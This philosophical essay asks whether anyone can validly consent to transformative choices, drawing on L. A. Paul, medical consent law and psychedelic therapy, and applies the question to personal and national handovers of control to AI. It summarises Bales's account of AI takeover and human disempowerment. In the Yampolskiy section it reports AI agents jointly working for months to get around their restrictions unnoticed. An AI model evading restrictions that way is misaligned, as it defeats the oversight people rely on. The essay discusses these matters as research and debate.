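# Valid consent to transformative and unforeseeable choices, such as ceding control to AI

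## What consent requires and what makes a choice transformative

Consent is the act by which a person permits others to do what they would otherwise have no right to do. For example, a patient's agreement makes a surgeon's cut treatment rather than battery. In most of their rules for valid consent, lawyers and medical ethicists assume that people can find out beforehand, at least roughly, what they are agreeing to. But people deciding whether to have a first child, join the army or emigrate cannot fully know what the new life will be like, and the experience may change what they care about. Giving artificial intelligence (AI) systems the final say over important decisions may be another such choice, for one person or for a whole country. Whether anyone can validly consent to it depends on the purpose of consent and on what exactly the chooser doesn't know.

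### What consent does

Consent is valid when it makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd wrote that consent can turn "a kidnapping into a Sunday drive", a phrase Edward Jacobs quotes in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (2023). According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, an article in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, valid consent requires that the person be capable of deciding for herself, agree voluntarily, and understand what she is authorizing.

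People consent to things under a description, and Nir Eyal (2025) includes this point in his definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for some other purpose. With AI, "Let the system manage my savings" and "let the system decide how many more years I have to work" might describe the same arrangement, and a person could sincerely agree to it under the first description and refuse it under the second.

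How much a person must understand to give valid consent varies widely with the setting. Jacobs points out that someone who orders champagne in a club without asking the price has still agreed to pay for it, and that a drunk first-time gambler who stakes his savings on a roulette wheel has consented to lose them. Medicine requires much more understanding, because the patient gives up important rights over her own body to someone who knows far more than she does. Jacobs observes that people speak of *informed* consent only in medicine and research.

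### The five elements and where they came from

Writers on informed consent usually divide it into five elements. The first is competence, the mental capacity to understand and decide. The second is disclosure, which means that the doctor or researcher tells the person the relevant facts. The third is understanding, which is separate from disclosure because a patient can be told her prognosis in obscure Latin and not understand it, while a specialist in her own disease may understand it without being told. The fourth is voluntariness, so a decision made under threat doesn't count. The fifth is the act of consenting, such as signing a form or holding out an arm to the nurse. Some authors use a finer list. The reference entry *Informed Consent: II. Meaning and Elements* adopts seven elements from the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who add the recommendation of a plan and split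 the final act into deciding on the plan and authorizing someone to carry it out.

The third element, understanding, is the one that transformative choices threaten. It requires the person to grasp the facts that matter to her decision. The legal history of informed consent is largely a history of courts working out which facts those are.

For most of medical history, doctors were not expected to inform their patients. The Hippocratic writings advise physicians to conceal a patient's condition from her. This changed first in research, after the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The first point of *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) requires an experimental subject to have legal capacity, free power of choice, and "sufficient knowledge and comprehension" of what the experiment involves. Ordinary treatment took longer to change. Most American courts that recognized a duty to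 disclose asked only whether a doctor had told the patient what doctors in the community customarily told. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected that test in *Canterbury v Spence* (1972). The judges reasoned that if the decision belongs to the patient, her need for information must set the limits of disclosure. They called a risk material when a reasonable person in her position would be likely to attach significance to it. They thought it unrealistic to make doctors discuss every remote risk, and they did not base the test purely on what the individual patient cared about because doctors would have had to guess what that was.

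The UK Supreme Court went further in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery had insulin-dependent diabetes, which tends to produce large babies, and there was a 9 to 10 per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk because the chance of serious harm to the baby was small (around 1 in 500 for an injury to the nerves of the arm, and much less for anything graver), and because she believed that women who were told would ask for caesarean sections, which she thought was against their interests. The baby suffered a severe injury from lack of oxygen. The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any risk that a reasonable person in her position would be likely to think significant, and of any risk that the doctor knows, or should know, *this* patient would care about.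 The second requirement came from an Australian case about a woman who was already blind in one eye, so a risk to the other eye mattered more to her than it would to most people.

The judges held that a risk's percentage alone cannot determine whether it is material, because its significance depends on what it would do to the patient's life and on what she hopes to gain. Lady Hale added that a patient may bring her own values to the choice, regardless of medical opinion. The modern legal test therefore relies heavily on the patient's values and assumes that she has a settled set of them to apply. It also assumes that the doctor has facts the patient lacks. Eyal reports that ethicists generally still accept consent as informed when nobody has the facts yet, as with the unknown side effects of a new drug.

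### Permission and fit with one's values

Jacobs distinguishes two functions of informed consent. The permission function authorizes the doctor to do what would otherwise violate the patient's rights. The values function helps the patient choose what suits her by letting her weigh the options against what she cares about. It fails, for example, when a woman who badly wants children accepts a treatment without knowing that it is likely to leave her sterile. Jacobs traces the values function to the doctor's duty to look after the patient's interests, a duty that a wine waiter, for example, does not have to customers.

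In most hospital cases one good conversation does both jobs, and so it is easy to miss that they can come apart. Jacobs has an example where they do. Someone offers to let you roll a die for $20, with a surprise if you roll a 1. You don't know how many sides the die has or what the surprise might be. Paying is perhaps foolish, and you certainly can't tell whether the gamble suits your values. Still, it would be odd to claim that the person who took your $20 had robbed you. (Jacobs's own conclusion about psychedelic therapy is that well-prepared patients can authorize it but cannot check it against their values.)

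### Paul's vampire

The idea of a transformative experience comes from the Yale philosopher L. A. Paul, whose 2014 book *Transformative Experience* opens with an offer from Dracula. You can become a vampire, but only tonight, and you can never change back. Your friends who have accepted are delighted with their new lives and urge you to join them, but they say you have to become a vampire to understand what is so good about it. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) also questions their testimony, since the bite itself may have distorted what they want.

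Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can be transformative. It is *epistemically* transformative when it is of a kind new to the person and teaches her what it is like, which she could not have learned any other way. It is *personally* transformative when it changes a core preference or how she defines the sort of person she is. A transformative experience in the strict sense is both. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of tasting durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time, which is epistemically transformative but leaves most people otherwise unchanged. Paul's main real-life example of an experience that is transformative in both ways is having a child.

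Paul also describes how the first change can lead to the second. Someone who has had the experience can imagine it accurately and think through situations that involve it, and what she finds may change what she values. Whether an experience is transformative can also depend on the person. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objected that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul replied that such a person may already have been transformed.

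A transformative choice is one in which at least one option may bring an experience of this sort. Paul writes that such choices pose a problem when people care about the subjective value of the outcome, meaning what it would be like for them to live it. The problem is much smaller for someone who joins the army purely out of duty and would join however it felt.

### What drops out of the sum

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, shows fairly exactly what is missing. The standard method multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates it with a $100 bet on a football team that has a 50 per cent chance of winning, where a win pays $105:

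0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.5

Not betting is worth 0, so a person who wants the highest expected value should bet.

Now take Dracula's offer, with invented numbers. Suppose staying human is worth 10. Suppose also that half of all new vampires thrive, which is worth 40, and half find eternity tedious, which is worth −10. The bite then comes to

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−10) = 15

and 15 beats 10. But where did the 40 come from? A human has no idea what thriving as a vampire is like, so she has no honest way to fill in that number. Call it *x*. The bite is now worth 0.5*x* − 5, which is more than 10 only if *x* is above 30, and whether it is above 30 is the very thing she cannot know. (The −10 is hardly more secure.) This is the gap that epistemic transformation leaves.

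Personal transformation raises a different problem, which would remain even if she had a reliable figure. Suppose that a thriving vampire life is worth 20 by her present values, which include sunshine and not drinking blood, and 60 by the values she would have afterwards. With everything else fixed, the bite scores 5 by her present values and 25 by her later ones, so she should refuse by the former and accept by the latter. The calculation doesn't settle which set of values she should use. The example also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the human and the vampire can score their lives on a common scale.

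A more cautious rule, such as picking the option with the least bad worst case, doesn't avoid this problem, because the person choosing still has to know how bad each worst case would be. Philosophers have proposed several ways to choose rationally despite these gaps in knowledge, and Paul disputes some of them.

### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

Someone considering Dracula's offer doesn't know how much they would value the outcomes. People can also be ignorant of the probabilities of outcomes, or of the outcomes themselves. Suppose you are about to draw from an urn. If you know it holds fifty red balls and fifty black ones, you face risk, because you know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If you know it holds red and black balls but not in what proportion, you face uncertainty, because you know the outcomes but not their probabilities. If the urn also contains a wasp, and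 it has never occurred to you that an urn might contain anything except balls, you are in a state of unawareness, because you haven't considered one of the possible outcomes.

Economists have a formal version of this. The survey *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) defines a person as unaware of an event when she cannot describe it using any of the states of the world she has in mind. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), a paper on how such a person should revise her beliefs, models her as understanding only part of a language. The model assumes that this part can grow but never shrink. At each stage, she can judge the probability of a statement only if she already understands it, so estimating more carefully does not make her aware of what she has missed. Her probabilities can add up to 1 and still leave out what actually happens, because they cover only the possibilities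 she has in mind.

None of these is quite the same as a transformative gap. The person facing Dracula knows that she may become a vampire, and if she accepts she can put the probability at 100 per cent, but she doesn't know what value being a vampire would have for her. In real life the gaps tend to occur together, and *Epistemically feasible choice*, a University of Queensland research project that Paul joined with the economist John Quiggin, treats them together. On its account, both individuals and policy-makers have to decide without being aware of every relevant possibility and without fully understanding consequences they have not yet experienced.

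### Ceding control to AI

Ceding control means giving an AI system the final say over decisions. This differs from taking its advice, because even a person who nearly always follows the advice can still decide otherwise.

The fullest vocabulary for what people might lose this way comes from Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, which is not the same as people handing it over, but his distinctions carry across. He starts from two senses of power. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and *power-to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things, above all to build a good life. From these he derives three forms of disempowerment:

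- **Domination:** someone or something holds illegitimate power over you, whether or not it ever uses that power. (Bales himself concentrates on cases where it does.)
- **Incapacitation:** you lose the power to make a good day-to-day life, for example because you can no longer get food and shelter or form relationships.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humans lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

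The word "illegitimate" matters because having power over people does not always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' agreement and for their benefit. The coach has power over the players, but it would be wrong to call them disempowered. Bales stays mostly neutral on what makes power over others illegitimate. He also largely leaves open how bad disempowerment would be, though he notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is not like a democracy's. His account therefore allows that people's agreement to an AI system's power over them could make that power more like the coach's.

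In one example, the *personal handover*, a woman lets an AI system decide about her money, health care and career. She might end up richer and healthier, with more power-to than before, while the system has a great deal of power over her. In another, the *national handover*, a country gives an AI system the final say over its budget and defence, with no end date. That is a large step towards disenfranchisement in Bales's sense, although he is writing about all of humanity, and a single country's handover would leave other governments in human hands.

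It seems plausible, but unproven, that the personal handover is transformative in Paul's sense. Paul has applied the vampire problem to technology that changes what its users want, in the Center for Humane Technology podcast episode *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), and the episode's page includes the question of what informed consent to such technology could mean. The episode was mainly about social media, and the claim that technology transforms people is a takeaway from the conversation, without data behind it. A handover might also not meet the epistemic half of Paul's definition. Living under an AI system's decisions might not feel very new, while the woman's ambitions drift over the years towards whatever the system arranges for her. That would be personal change with little epistemic change, and arguably more worrying, since she would have no striking new experience to alert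 her to it.

Paul's definitions don't apply directly to a country, because they concern what an experience is like for the person who has it, and a country has no single point of view. Unawareness applies most easily, since a government can fail to list a possible outcome just as a person can. The shift in values applies more loosely, through citizens whose expectations change and children who grow up never having seen an elected minister set a budget.

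### Consent, rationality and good outcomes

Whether a person could consent to a choice, whether the choice was rational and whether it turned out well are separate questions that can have different answers. Jacobs's die-roller gives valid permission but makes a poor choice. The football bettor chooses rationally and still loses half the time. A surgeon who lies to a patient wrongs her even if she reasons flawlessly from the false information and recovers completely.

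In current medical practice, a good outcome doesn't make up for a lack of consent. Eyal imagines patients who refuse a treatment that a highly reliable algorithm predicts they would be glad to have had. Doctors who respect informed consent would have to accept that refusal, even if the prediction is right. Eyal also reviews the main theories of well-being and finds that, under each of them, informed consent sometimes fails to make a patient's life better.

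Paul's argument, as she states it, is about whether a person can choose rationally and authentically when she cannot know what she is choosing. To conclude from it that a woman cannot validly hand her affairs to an AI system, we need a further premise that permission fails whenever the person giving it cannot weigh the options by her own values. The die-roller example gives a reason to doubt that premise for small wagers between strangers. It is much less clear that it gives a reason to doubt it for an arrangement covering a person's health and livelihood, or a country's defence.

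## The view that no one can consent to what cannot be understood

That further premise has defenders. They hold that a person can't permit what she can't understand, and that nobody can understand a life she has never lived. The argument has four steps:

1. A person validly consents to something only if she understands the facts that matter to her decision.
2. When a choice may transform her, those facts include what her life will be like afterwards and what sort of person she will have become.
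3. She cannot know either of these until she has made the choice and lived with it.
4. So she cannot validly consent to it.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. If all three are true, even a woman who is delighted with her new life never validly agreed to it. Step 1 is close to orthodoxy in medicine but much less secure outside it, as the champagne drinker shows. Step 2 extends the reasoning of the *Montgomery* judges. If a doctor must mention a small risk because this particular patient would care about it, it would be odd to treat a change in what she cares about as unimportant. Step 3 is Paul's claim about transformative experience.

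### Surrogacy and the saxophonist

An early version of the argument concerned surrogacy contracts, in which a woman agrees to carry a child and hand it over after the birth. Dodds and Jones (1989) objected in *Surrogacy and Autonomy* that even if she signs voluntarily, she can't predict how the pregnancy will affect her. She may sincerely believe that she will feel nothing for the baby, and try to make sure of it, and still become deeply attached. Those feelings bear on whether she should give up the child, but they develop only after she has signed, so she can't take them into account when she agrees.

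This version applies even if the woman's values stay the same throughout, because all she lacks is knowledge of her own future feelings. But her ignorance may not fully explain the objection. Suppose the contract let her decide after the birth whether to keep the baby. She would know no more when she signed, yet most of the objection would be gone. Gillam, in *Surrogacy, Autonomy and Promising*, largely accepts that a surrogate's emotional response is unpredictable, then asks whether and how that matters morally, which is a fair question for anyone who relies on step 1.

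Paul gives the example of a blind saxophonist who could gain sight through surgery. His surgeons can tell him the success rate and how long he will spend in hospital, but not what seeing is like. A surrogate may have had children before, but the saxophonist has no similar experience from which to work out what seeing is like. He also can't know what place music would have in his life once he no longer lived mainly by sound. Most sighted people would call sight a benefit, so the example separates the problem of not knowing what one is choosing from the risk of harm.

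### Jacobs's narrower conclusion

In *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, Jacobs adds evidence that changes of this kind happen to actual patients. One of the studies he reviews gave psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, to people who wanted to stop smoking. They smoked 18 cigarettes a day on average and had already tried to quit seven times. Many of those who succeeded said afterwards that quitting, the reason they had volunteered, was one of the least important effects of the treatment.

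Jacobs also cites a pooled analysis of psilocybin studies in which 18 per cent of participants reported that their values had changed for the better and 5 per cent that they had changed for the worse. He calls the evidence preliminary. The figures give the four-step argument only limited support, because most participants reported no change in their values and a doctor can tell patients the percentages. A patient can therefore learn roughly how likely she is to change, but not what the change would be like or how she would then judge the life she had before. Jacobs says that in ordinary medical uncertainty a patient can make a best guess about which option suits her, whereas here she can only guess.

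Jacobs doesn't conclude that the treatment is an assault. Other ethicists have proposed that doctors warn patients that they may feel they have lost themselves, or may become more spiritual, and introduce them to people who have had the treatment. Jacobs thinks patients prepared this way tend to understand enough to authorize the treatment, even by medicine's stricter standard. Consent can therefore still serve its permission function, but not its values function, because no amount of preparation lets a patient weigh a self she hasn't yet become against the one she has.

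On this reading, step 1 treats two requirements as one. A person needs some understanding to permit a treatment and much more to tell whether it is right for her, and transformative ignorance removes only the second kind of understanding. Jacobs concludes that full informed consent to the transformative part of the therapy is impossible, so doctors can't be required to obtain it. He would keep valid consent as a safeguard and give the rest a different name, such as "reflective commitment". He also accepts that people validly consent to marriage without being able to foresee it, although the four-step argument, taken at face value, would rule out consent to both marriage and parenthood.

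### Patients who can't use what they know

Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, look at the problem from the doctor's side. They describe five patients based on real ones from plastic surgery departments. One is a 55-year-old whose surgeons removed a cancer from the tongue and the floor of the mouth and rebuilt the area with skin and fat from the forearm. The surgeons had explained at length how this would affect eating, drinking and speaking, and the patient was satisfied with the explanation. Six months later the patient was in very low spirits and resented the operation. The patient didn't dispute having known what to expect, but struggled to say what was wrong.

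Under British guidance for doctors, patients have the capacity to make a decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use it to decide, and communicate their decision. The cancer patient seems to have had trouble only with using it. According to Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, this leaves the doctor with a dilemma. If she treats the choice as a normal one, some amount of information ought to make the patient sufficiently informed, but she will never find it. If she treats the choice as transformative, she has to give up the assumption that the patient can weigh the options, and so loses her grounds for deciding what to tell him. They think that doctors in practice nearly always treat the choice as normal, because they have no guidance on how to do anything else.

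One objection is that medicine already copes with ignorance in trials of experimental drugs. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon answer that in a trial the doctor can name the relevant risks, such as a severe allergic reaction or death, and lacks only their probabilities. Knowing those probabilities would remove most of the problem in a trial, but not in the cancer patient's case. They reject proposals to lower or raise the amount of information that consent requires, because they think information is the wrong thing to adjust.

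The five cases illustrate this but are weak evidence for it. A 22-year-old who says that a nose operation "wasn't what I expected it to be like" may simply be disappointed, and a 50-year-old who chose to lose a finger rather than face months of physiotherapy was content with the decision three months later. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon claim that a doctor can follow the consent procedure perfectly, and believe that she has supported the patient's decision, when she hasn't. They don't claim that the surgeons wronged anyone.

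The guidance counts using information as part of capacity, but Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon decline to call these patients incompetent, because nothing is wrong with the patients' minds. More generally, if being unable to foresee a transformation made a person incompetent, no one would be competent to choose one. The idea of capacity could then no longer be used to pick out people who need someone else to decide for them, since anyone else would be just as ignorant. Defenders of the argument do better to say that the person is able to decide but that nobody can have the understanding she needs.

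### Yampolskiy on consent to AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the corresponding argument about AI. He thinks people could never control a superintelligence, meaning a system that is better than every human at everything. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from 2024, Fridman said that policymakers would weigh 30,000 or 40,000 American road deaths a year against the benefits of driving and accept the deaths. Yampolskiy replied that this kind of comparison requires data. With an AI system that nobody can predict, explain or control, he said, we might gain $10 trillion and lose an unknown number of people. He argued that building one would be an experiment on eight billion humans without their consent. Even if they wanted to consent, "they can't because they cannot give informed consent", since they don't understand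 what they would be agreeing to.

A government could address the complaint that nobody has asked people by asking them, but that wouldn't address the claim that their answer wouldn't count. A few minutes later, Yampolskiy predicted that people would demand AI control if it proved safer and got better results. So on his view, people might eagerly hand over control without giving informed consent.

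Yampolskiy's worry is about what the system will do, while Paul's is about what it would be like for someone to live with the result, and who they would be by then. Suppose the woman in the personal handover had an accurate list of every decision the system would make for her over the next twenty years. That would fully answer Yampolskiy's worry, but she still wouldn't know what it is like to live for twenty years without making those decisions herself, or whether she would mind by the end.

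Yampolskiy has two technical grounds for saying that people can't understand such systems. The first is that any explanation simple enough to follow is somewhat false. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a neural network that bases a decision on a hundred features of a case. A list of all hundred, with their weights, would be useless to a human, so an explanation might include only the one or two that counted most. But the others also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different.

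That alone doesn't make consent invalid. Patients have never needed to know everything about their treatment. Jacobs gives the example of whether a needle is 16-gauge or 18-gauge, which they can safely ignore. The omitted features matter only if the woman would care about one of them. If the system steers her away from a job partly because people with her medical history tend to leave it early, she might care about that very much, but she wouldn't learn it from a summary that gave only salary and commuting time. A doctor knows she is leaving out the needle's gauge and can judge that it is trivial. It's much less obvious that anyone could make that judgement about the 98 features.

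The other ground is unpredictability. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines it as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take, even when they know its ultimate goals. To prove that a superintelligence is unpredictable, he supposes that a person could accurately predict its decisions. She could then make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as the system. By definition nobody is, so she can't predict them. At most, this proof shows that she can't predict *every* decision, and plenty of individual decisions by a cleverer agent are easy to predict. Yampolskiy himself allows that people may do better than chance. Since people have always been able to give informed consent based on probabilities, he also needs to show that they would care about the part they can't predict.

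Fridman objected, more practically, that AI systems improve gradually enough for people to gather data on their risks along the way. Yampolskiy answered that developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that thousands of AI agents had worked together for four months to get around their restrictions before anyone noticed. This incident supports his point that the data can arrive late. It also partly supports Fridman, because people did find out and now know more about such systems.

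### Predicting the win without the moves

If you play a chess master, you can be nearly certain that you will lose, but you can't predict how. If you could predict all her moves, you would be a master too. Yampolskiy gives a similar example: the developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, didn't know what it would play on any given turn, but they knew it would try to win. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who finds it odd that intelligence combines unpredictable actions with predictable outcomes. Yampolskiy's own paper therefore suggests a reply to his argument about consent. If only an AI's actions are unpredictable, people might validly consent to the outcome, much as a patient consents to the removal of her appendix without knowing where each stitch will go.

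The reply works only if someone knows what outcome the system is aiming for. In chess, the rules fix what counts as winning, and the computer has no other aim. Yampolskiy notes that in most real cases people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in abstract terms such as "make the world better". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom he quotes as a sceptic about unpredictability, thinks one could predict a good deal about a world run by superintelligent systems by working out what values their creators would give them. He may be right, but such a forecast would be only as reliable as our knowledge of those values.

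Chess is also unusual in that only the result matters, so a player who wins has no reason to regret sacrificing a queen. Yampolskiy writes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that the great majority of them are unsafe, mostly because of their side effects. A surgeon works within fairly narrow limits, which the patient can ask about. But if a system is free to choose how to make a woman prosperous by the age of sixty, the path it chooses will be most of the outcome for her, because she will live through it for decades. It may include leaving her city or giving up work she loved.

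How far the chess reply helps depends on the system, and Yampolskiy would agree with part of this. In the 2026 interview he distinguished general superintelligence from narrow tools, which he supports. Someone who builds a program to schedule flights can list the ways it might go wrong and check, for example, that it never books a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive. Yampolskiy doesn't think anyone could write such a list for a system that can do new physics. His argument against consent therefore applies to general systems far more capable than people, not to every transfer of a decision to a machine.

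### The two handovers

In the personal handover, the four-step argument looks weakest if we split the arrangement into parts. Suppose the woman lets one system move her savings between a few funds, within a limit on losses that she has set. She can understand what matters about this because the aim is clear, she can look at past results, and the worst outcome is losing a sum of money. It would be hard to call this choice transformative. The argument gains force when a single system decides about her money, health and career together, because there is no score for how well it has done and each decision affects what she will want from the next. She then can't know what her life will be like or what she will come to value.

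This still doesn't show that she can't give permission. If Jacobs is right, a company that explained all this to her honestly could have her authorization to run the system, and wouldn't be wrongfully interfering in her life. But neither she nor the company could claim to know that the arrangement suited her. She would be as vulnerable as a patient, so a provider that took over her medical decisions would arguably take on a doctor's duty to help her choose by her own values, but couldn't fulfill it.

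The national handover is harder to fit into the four steps, since it isn't obvious who has to understand it. Ministers might grasp the technical evidence and voters might not. But the facts that matter to the decision plausibly include what it would be like for citizens to live in a country where no person they can vote out controls the budget, and what they would come to expect of a government after thirty years of it. Nobody has lived in such a country, so nobody can give even the unreliable testimony that Paul's vampires offer.

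Officials will have some evidence from using AI systems as advisers. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes institutions beginning to delegate judgement to systems whose reasoning they can't fully examine, in fields such as military logistics and financial risk, and warns that a model may be right often enough to become indispensable. A good record as an adviser is evidence of competence, but it is weaker evidence of how a handover would go, because officials could still reject the system's worst suggestions while it was advising them.

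The chess test also gives different results for the two halves of the national handover, defence and the budget. Defence has something like a winning condition, so a government might reasonably predict that a very capable system would deter or defeat an attacker. It couldn't predict how, and citizens might find some of the methods abhorrent. A budget has no winning condition, because people disagree about what it is for. The handover also has no end date, so the country would be agreeing to whatever the system later became. Yampolskiy expects such systems to keep learning and eventually to modify themselves. Even voters who perfectly understood the system they approved could infer little about the one making decisions forty years later.

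## The view that one can consent to not knowing

Opponents of the four-step argument think its first step demands too much understanding. Suppose a company tells the woman in the personal handover, truthfully, that nobody can say what her life will be like in ten years or whether she will still want the same things. She thinks about it for a month and agrees. She knows that she doesn't know how it will turn out and has accepted that as part of the deal, so if her life then takes a strange turn, nobody has deceived her.

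This view relies on the idea that consent gives people control over what is theirs. Dougherty (2020), in *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, describes each person as sovereign over a domain that includes her body and her property. Rights protect the domain, and she has the authority to relax that protection to let someone in. This account doesn't require her to use that authority wisely. According to Manson (2018), in *The Scope of Consent*, people can consent for good reasons or bad ones, on a whim, or to impress the boss. If a woman can lend her car for a silly reason, it would be odd if she couldn't lend it without knowing where the borrower will drive. A rule that cancelled her agreement whenever she couldn't foresee the result would also stop her from making her biggest decisions.

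Dougherty is much stricter about pressure. If someone consents because she believes, or even half suspects, that she will suffer a wrongful penalty for refusing, her consent is invalid, even if nobody meant to impose it. So if the woman agrees partly because she fears the company will leak her medical records, the company has no valid permission. Dougherty also accepts that consent can be invalid because the person knows too little. The idea of sovereignty therefore makes it plausible that consent to the unknown is valid, but doesn't prove it.

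### Consent as a limited waiver

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill treat consent as waiving rights and obligations in controlled and specific ways, but argue that it can never be fully specific. Manson's later chapter explains how such a waiver works. A patient who consents to an operation on her ear keeps her right against being cut, but makes an exception for certain people to do a certain kind of thing, so her leg is as protected as before.

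Manson then imagines a nurse who takes blood with a syringe made in Scotland. The patient has no idea where it was made, so she can't have agreed to a Scottish syringe, yet she has clearly permitted its use. Any action has countless features that nobody involved knows about, and if consent covered only the known ones, no one could consent to anything. On Manson's account, the patient needs to know that the nurse is going to do something that would violate her rights without permission, namely puncture her skin, and she must intend to make an exception for that kind of act.

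On this account, people can consent to some open-ended arrangements. Biobanks keep tissue samples and genetic data for research projects that no one has designed yet, and Manson thinks donors can permit those projects. He calls such consent "open-but-bounded". If you ask a grocer for five red apples, any five red ones will do, but you haven't asked for green ones. Similarly, the donor has permitted many unknown kinds of research, but not the sale of her data or its use by the police.

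Manson adds that *informed* consent is a separate, more demanding doctrine, under which doctors must provide specific information and patients should base their decisions on it. So his account explains the permission function of consent, by showing how someone can give permission without foresight, but it doesn't explain how she could tell whether the arrangement suits her.

### Where the permission stops

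If consent has limits, something must determine what they are. Dougherty has written a book on this, also called *The Scope of Consent*. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* illustrates the problem with an owner who tells a friend that he can stay at her summer home while she is away. The question is whether her consent also covers bringing his dog.

On one view, consent covers what the person giving it intends to permit. On another, she must also communicate that intention to the other person. Dougherty rejects both views, partly because of cases like the following. A homeowner tells a guest, "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. She seems to have permitted the Labrador, even if she privately wanted no Labradors in the house. Dougherty instead holds that an act falls within someone's consent when the evidence sufficiently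 supports reading her agreement as meant to cover it. That includes evidence the other person has a duty to gather, for instance by asking her. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

Woodard objects that this is very hard to apply. The friend would have to weigh conventions, past conversations, the owner's personality and how much trouble it would be to check, and the friend and the owner might well disagree about what it was reasonable to infer. The objection seems fair, though the friend could settle most questions about the dog by phoning the owner.

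### Telling patients that they may change

In *Ethics and ego dissolution*, Smith and Sisti (2020) work out what doctors should tell patients who are considering psilocybin treatment. For an ordinary antidepressant, they think a few minutes is enough to cover the common side effects and the rare dangerous ones, because those are what a reasonable person mostly cares about. Psilocybin can also change what patients believe and value, so they propose an enhanced consent process that covers these changes, the risk of severe anxiety, psychosis or reliving a trauma, and whether the patient would want a therapist to hold her hand.

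Under their suggested wording about personality, the doctor would tell patients bluntly that they may become more open to new experiences and feel closer to nature, and that their families may find them different. The doctor would add, "You may become more spiritual—whether or not you currently consider yourself spiritual." The doctor would also explain that the benefits may depend on these changes, admit that no one can say exactly what the experience is like, and then ask, "Would any of these changes be difficult for you?"

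Smith and Sisti describe an atheist who accepts that other people on psilocybin feel that they have met God, but assumes that she would never take such an encounter for real. She knows the facts but fails to apply them to herself. A good doctor could correct that in conversation without conveying what the encounter is like, and she might then refuse the drug. One worry is that the drug may work partly by making people suggestible, so candour could weaken the treatment. Smith and Sisti reply that doctors must still tell patients about this effect, since some may not want a drug that makes them readier to adopt new beliefs.

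Kious, Peterson and McGuire (2024), in *Are Psychedelic Experiences Transformative?*, doubt that transformative experiences pose a special problem. They argue that every experience gives us knowledge we can't get any other way, and that nobody knows exactly what appendicitis is like without having had it. They conclude that being transformative is a matter of degree and that the label marks no useful distinction. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because differences of degree can still matter, as the difference between a warm bath and a scalding one does.

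Kious and colleagues' other arguments are better. If not knowing what life will be like afterwards made consent impossible, patients couldn't consent to a life-saving amputation, and almost everyone thinks they can. Patients need adequate rather than complete understanding, and it would be unreasonable to demand that a doctor predict exactly how a treatment will affect their values. A patient with no decisive reason either way can still simply pick. Kious and colleagues call such a choice *arational* because reasons don't settle it, whereas an irrational choice would go against her reasons.

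They also answer Jacobs's worry that a patient who can't foresee her later values can't choose authentically. They think she uses her current values to judge a range of possible futures, including some in which her values are different. Someone who doesn't care much about his health might still want to become a person who does. One of the three says they have no interest in taking a psychedelic, largely because they like their present values. This answer works well for refusals and for people who know how they want to change, but it is less help to someone who has no idea how she would change.

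The dispute with Jacobs is partly about words, since he too thinks that well-prepared patients can authorize the treatment. The substantive difference is that Jacobs asks whether the patient can weigh the options by her own values, while Kious and colleagues look at the conduct of the person asking for consent. They hold that consent under deep uncertainty is valid and informed as long as that person does everything possible to support a good choice.

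They also noted that no study had measured how often psychedelic experiences are transformative in Paul's sense, or how that affects people's decisions. A team that included McGuire then looked into this. *A Transformative Trip?* (Neitzke-Spruill, Beit and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people who had taken psychedelics at retreats. Twenty described insights that seemed out of reach without the drug, and all but one described changes in their identity, values, desires or behaviour, most often behaviour. The team thinks these results raise concerns about consent. But the results describe what the experience did to people, not whether they had felt able to decide on it. A person can feel ready to decide and still learn something she couldn't have expected. People who go to retreats may also hope for insight more than most patients do.

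### Marriage, jobs and children

Smith and Sisti defend this kind of consent mainly by arguing that people already accept it in ordinary life. People marry, begin relationships, change jobs and move house without being able to fully imagine what will follow, and hardly anyone thinks their consent is defective.

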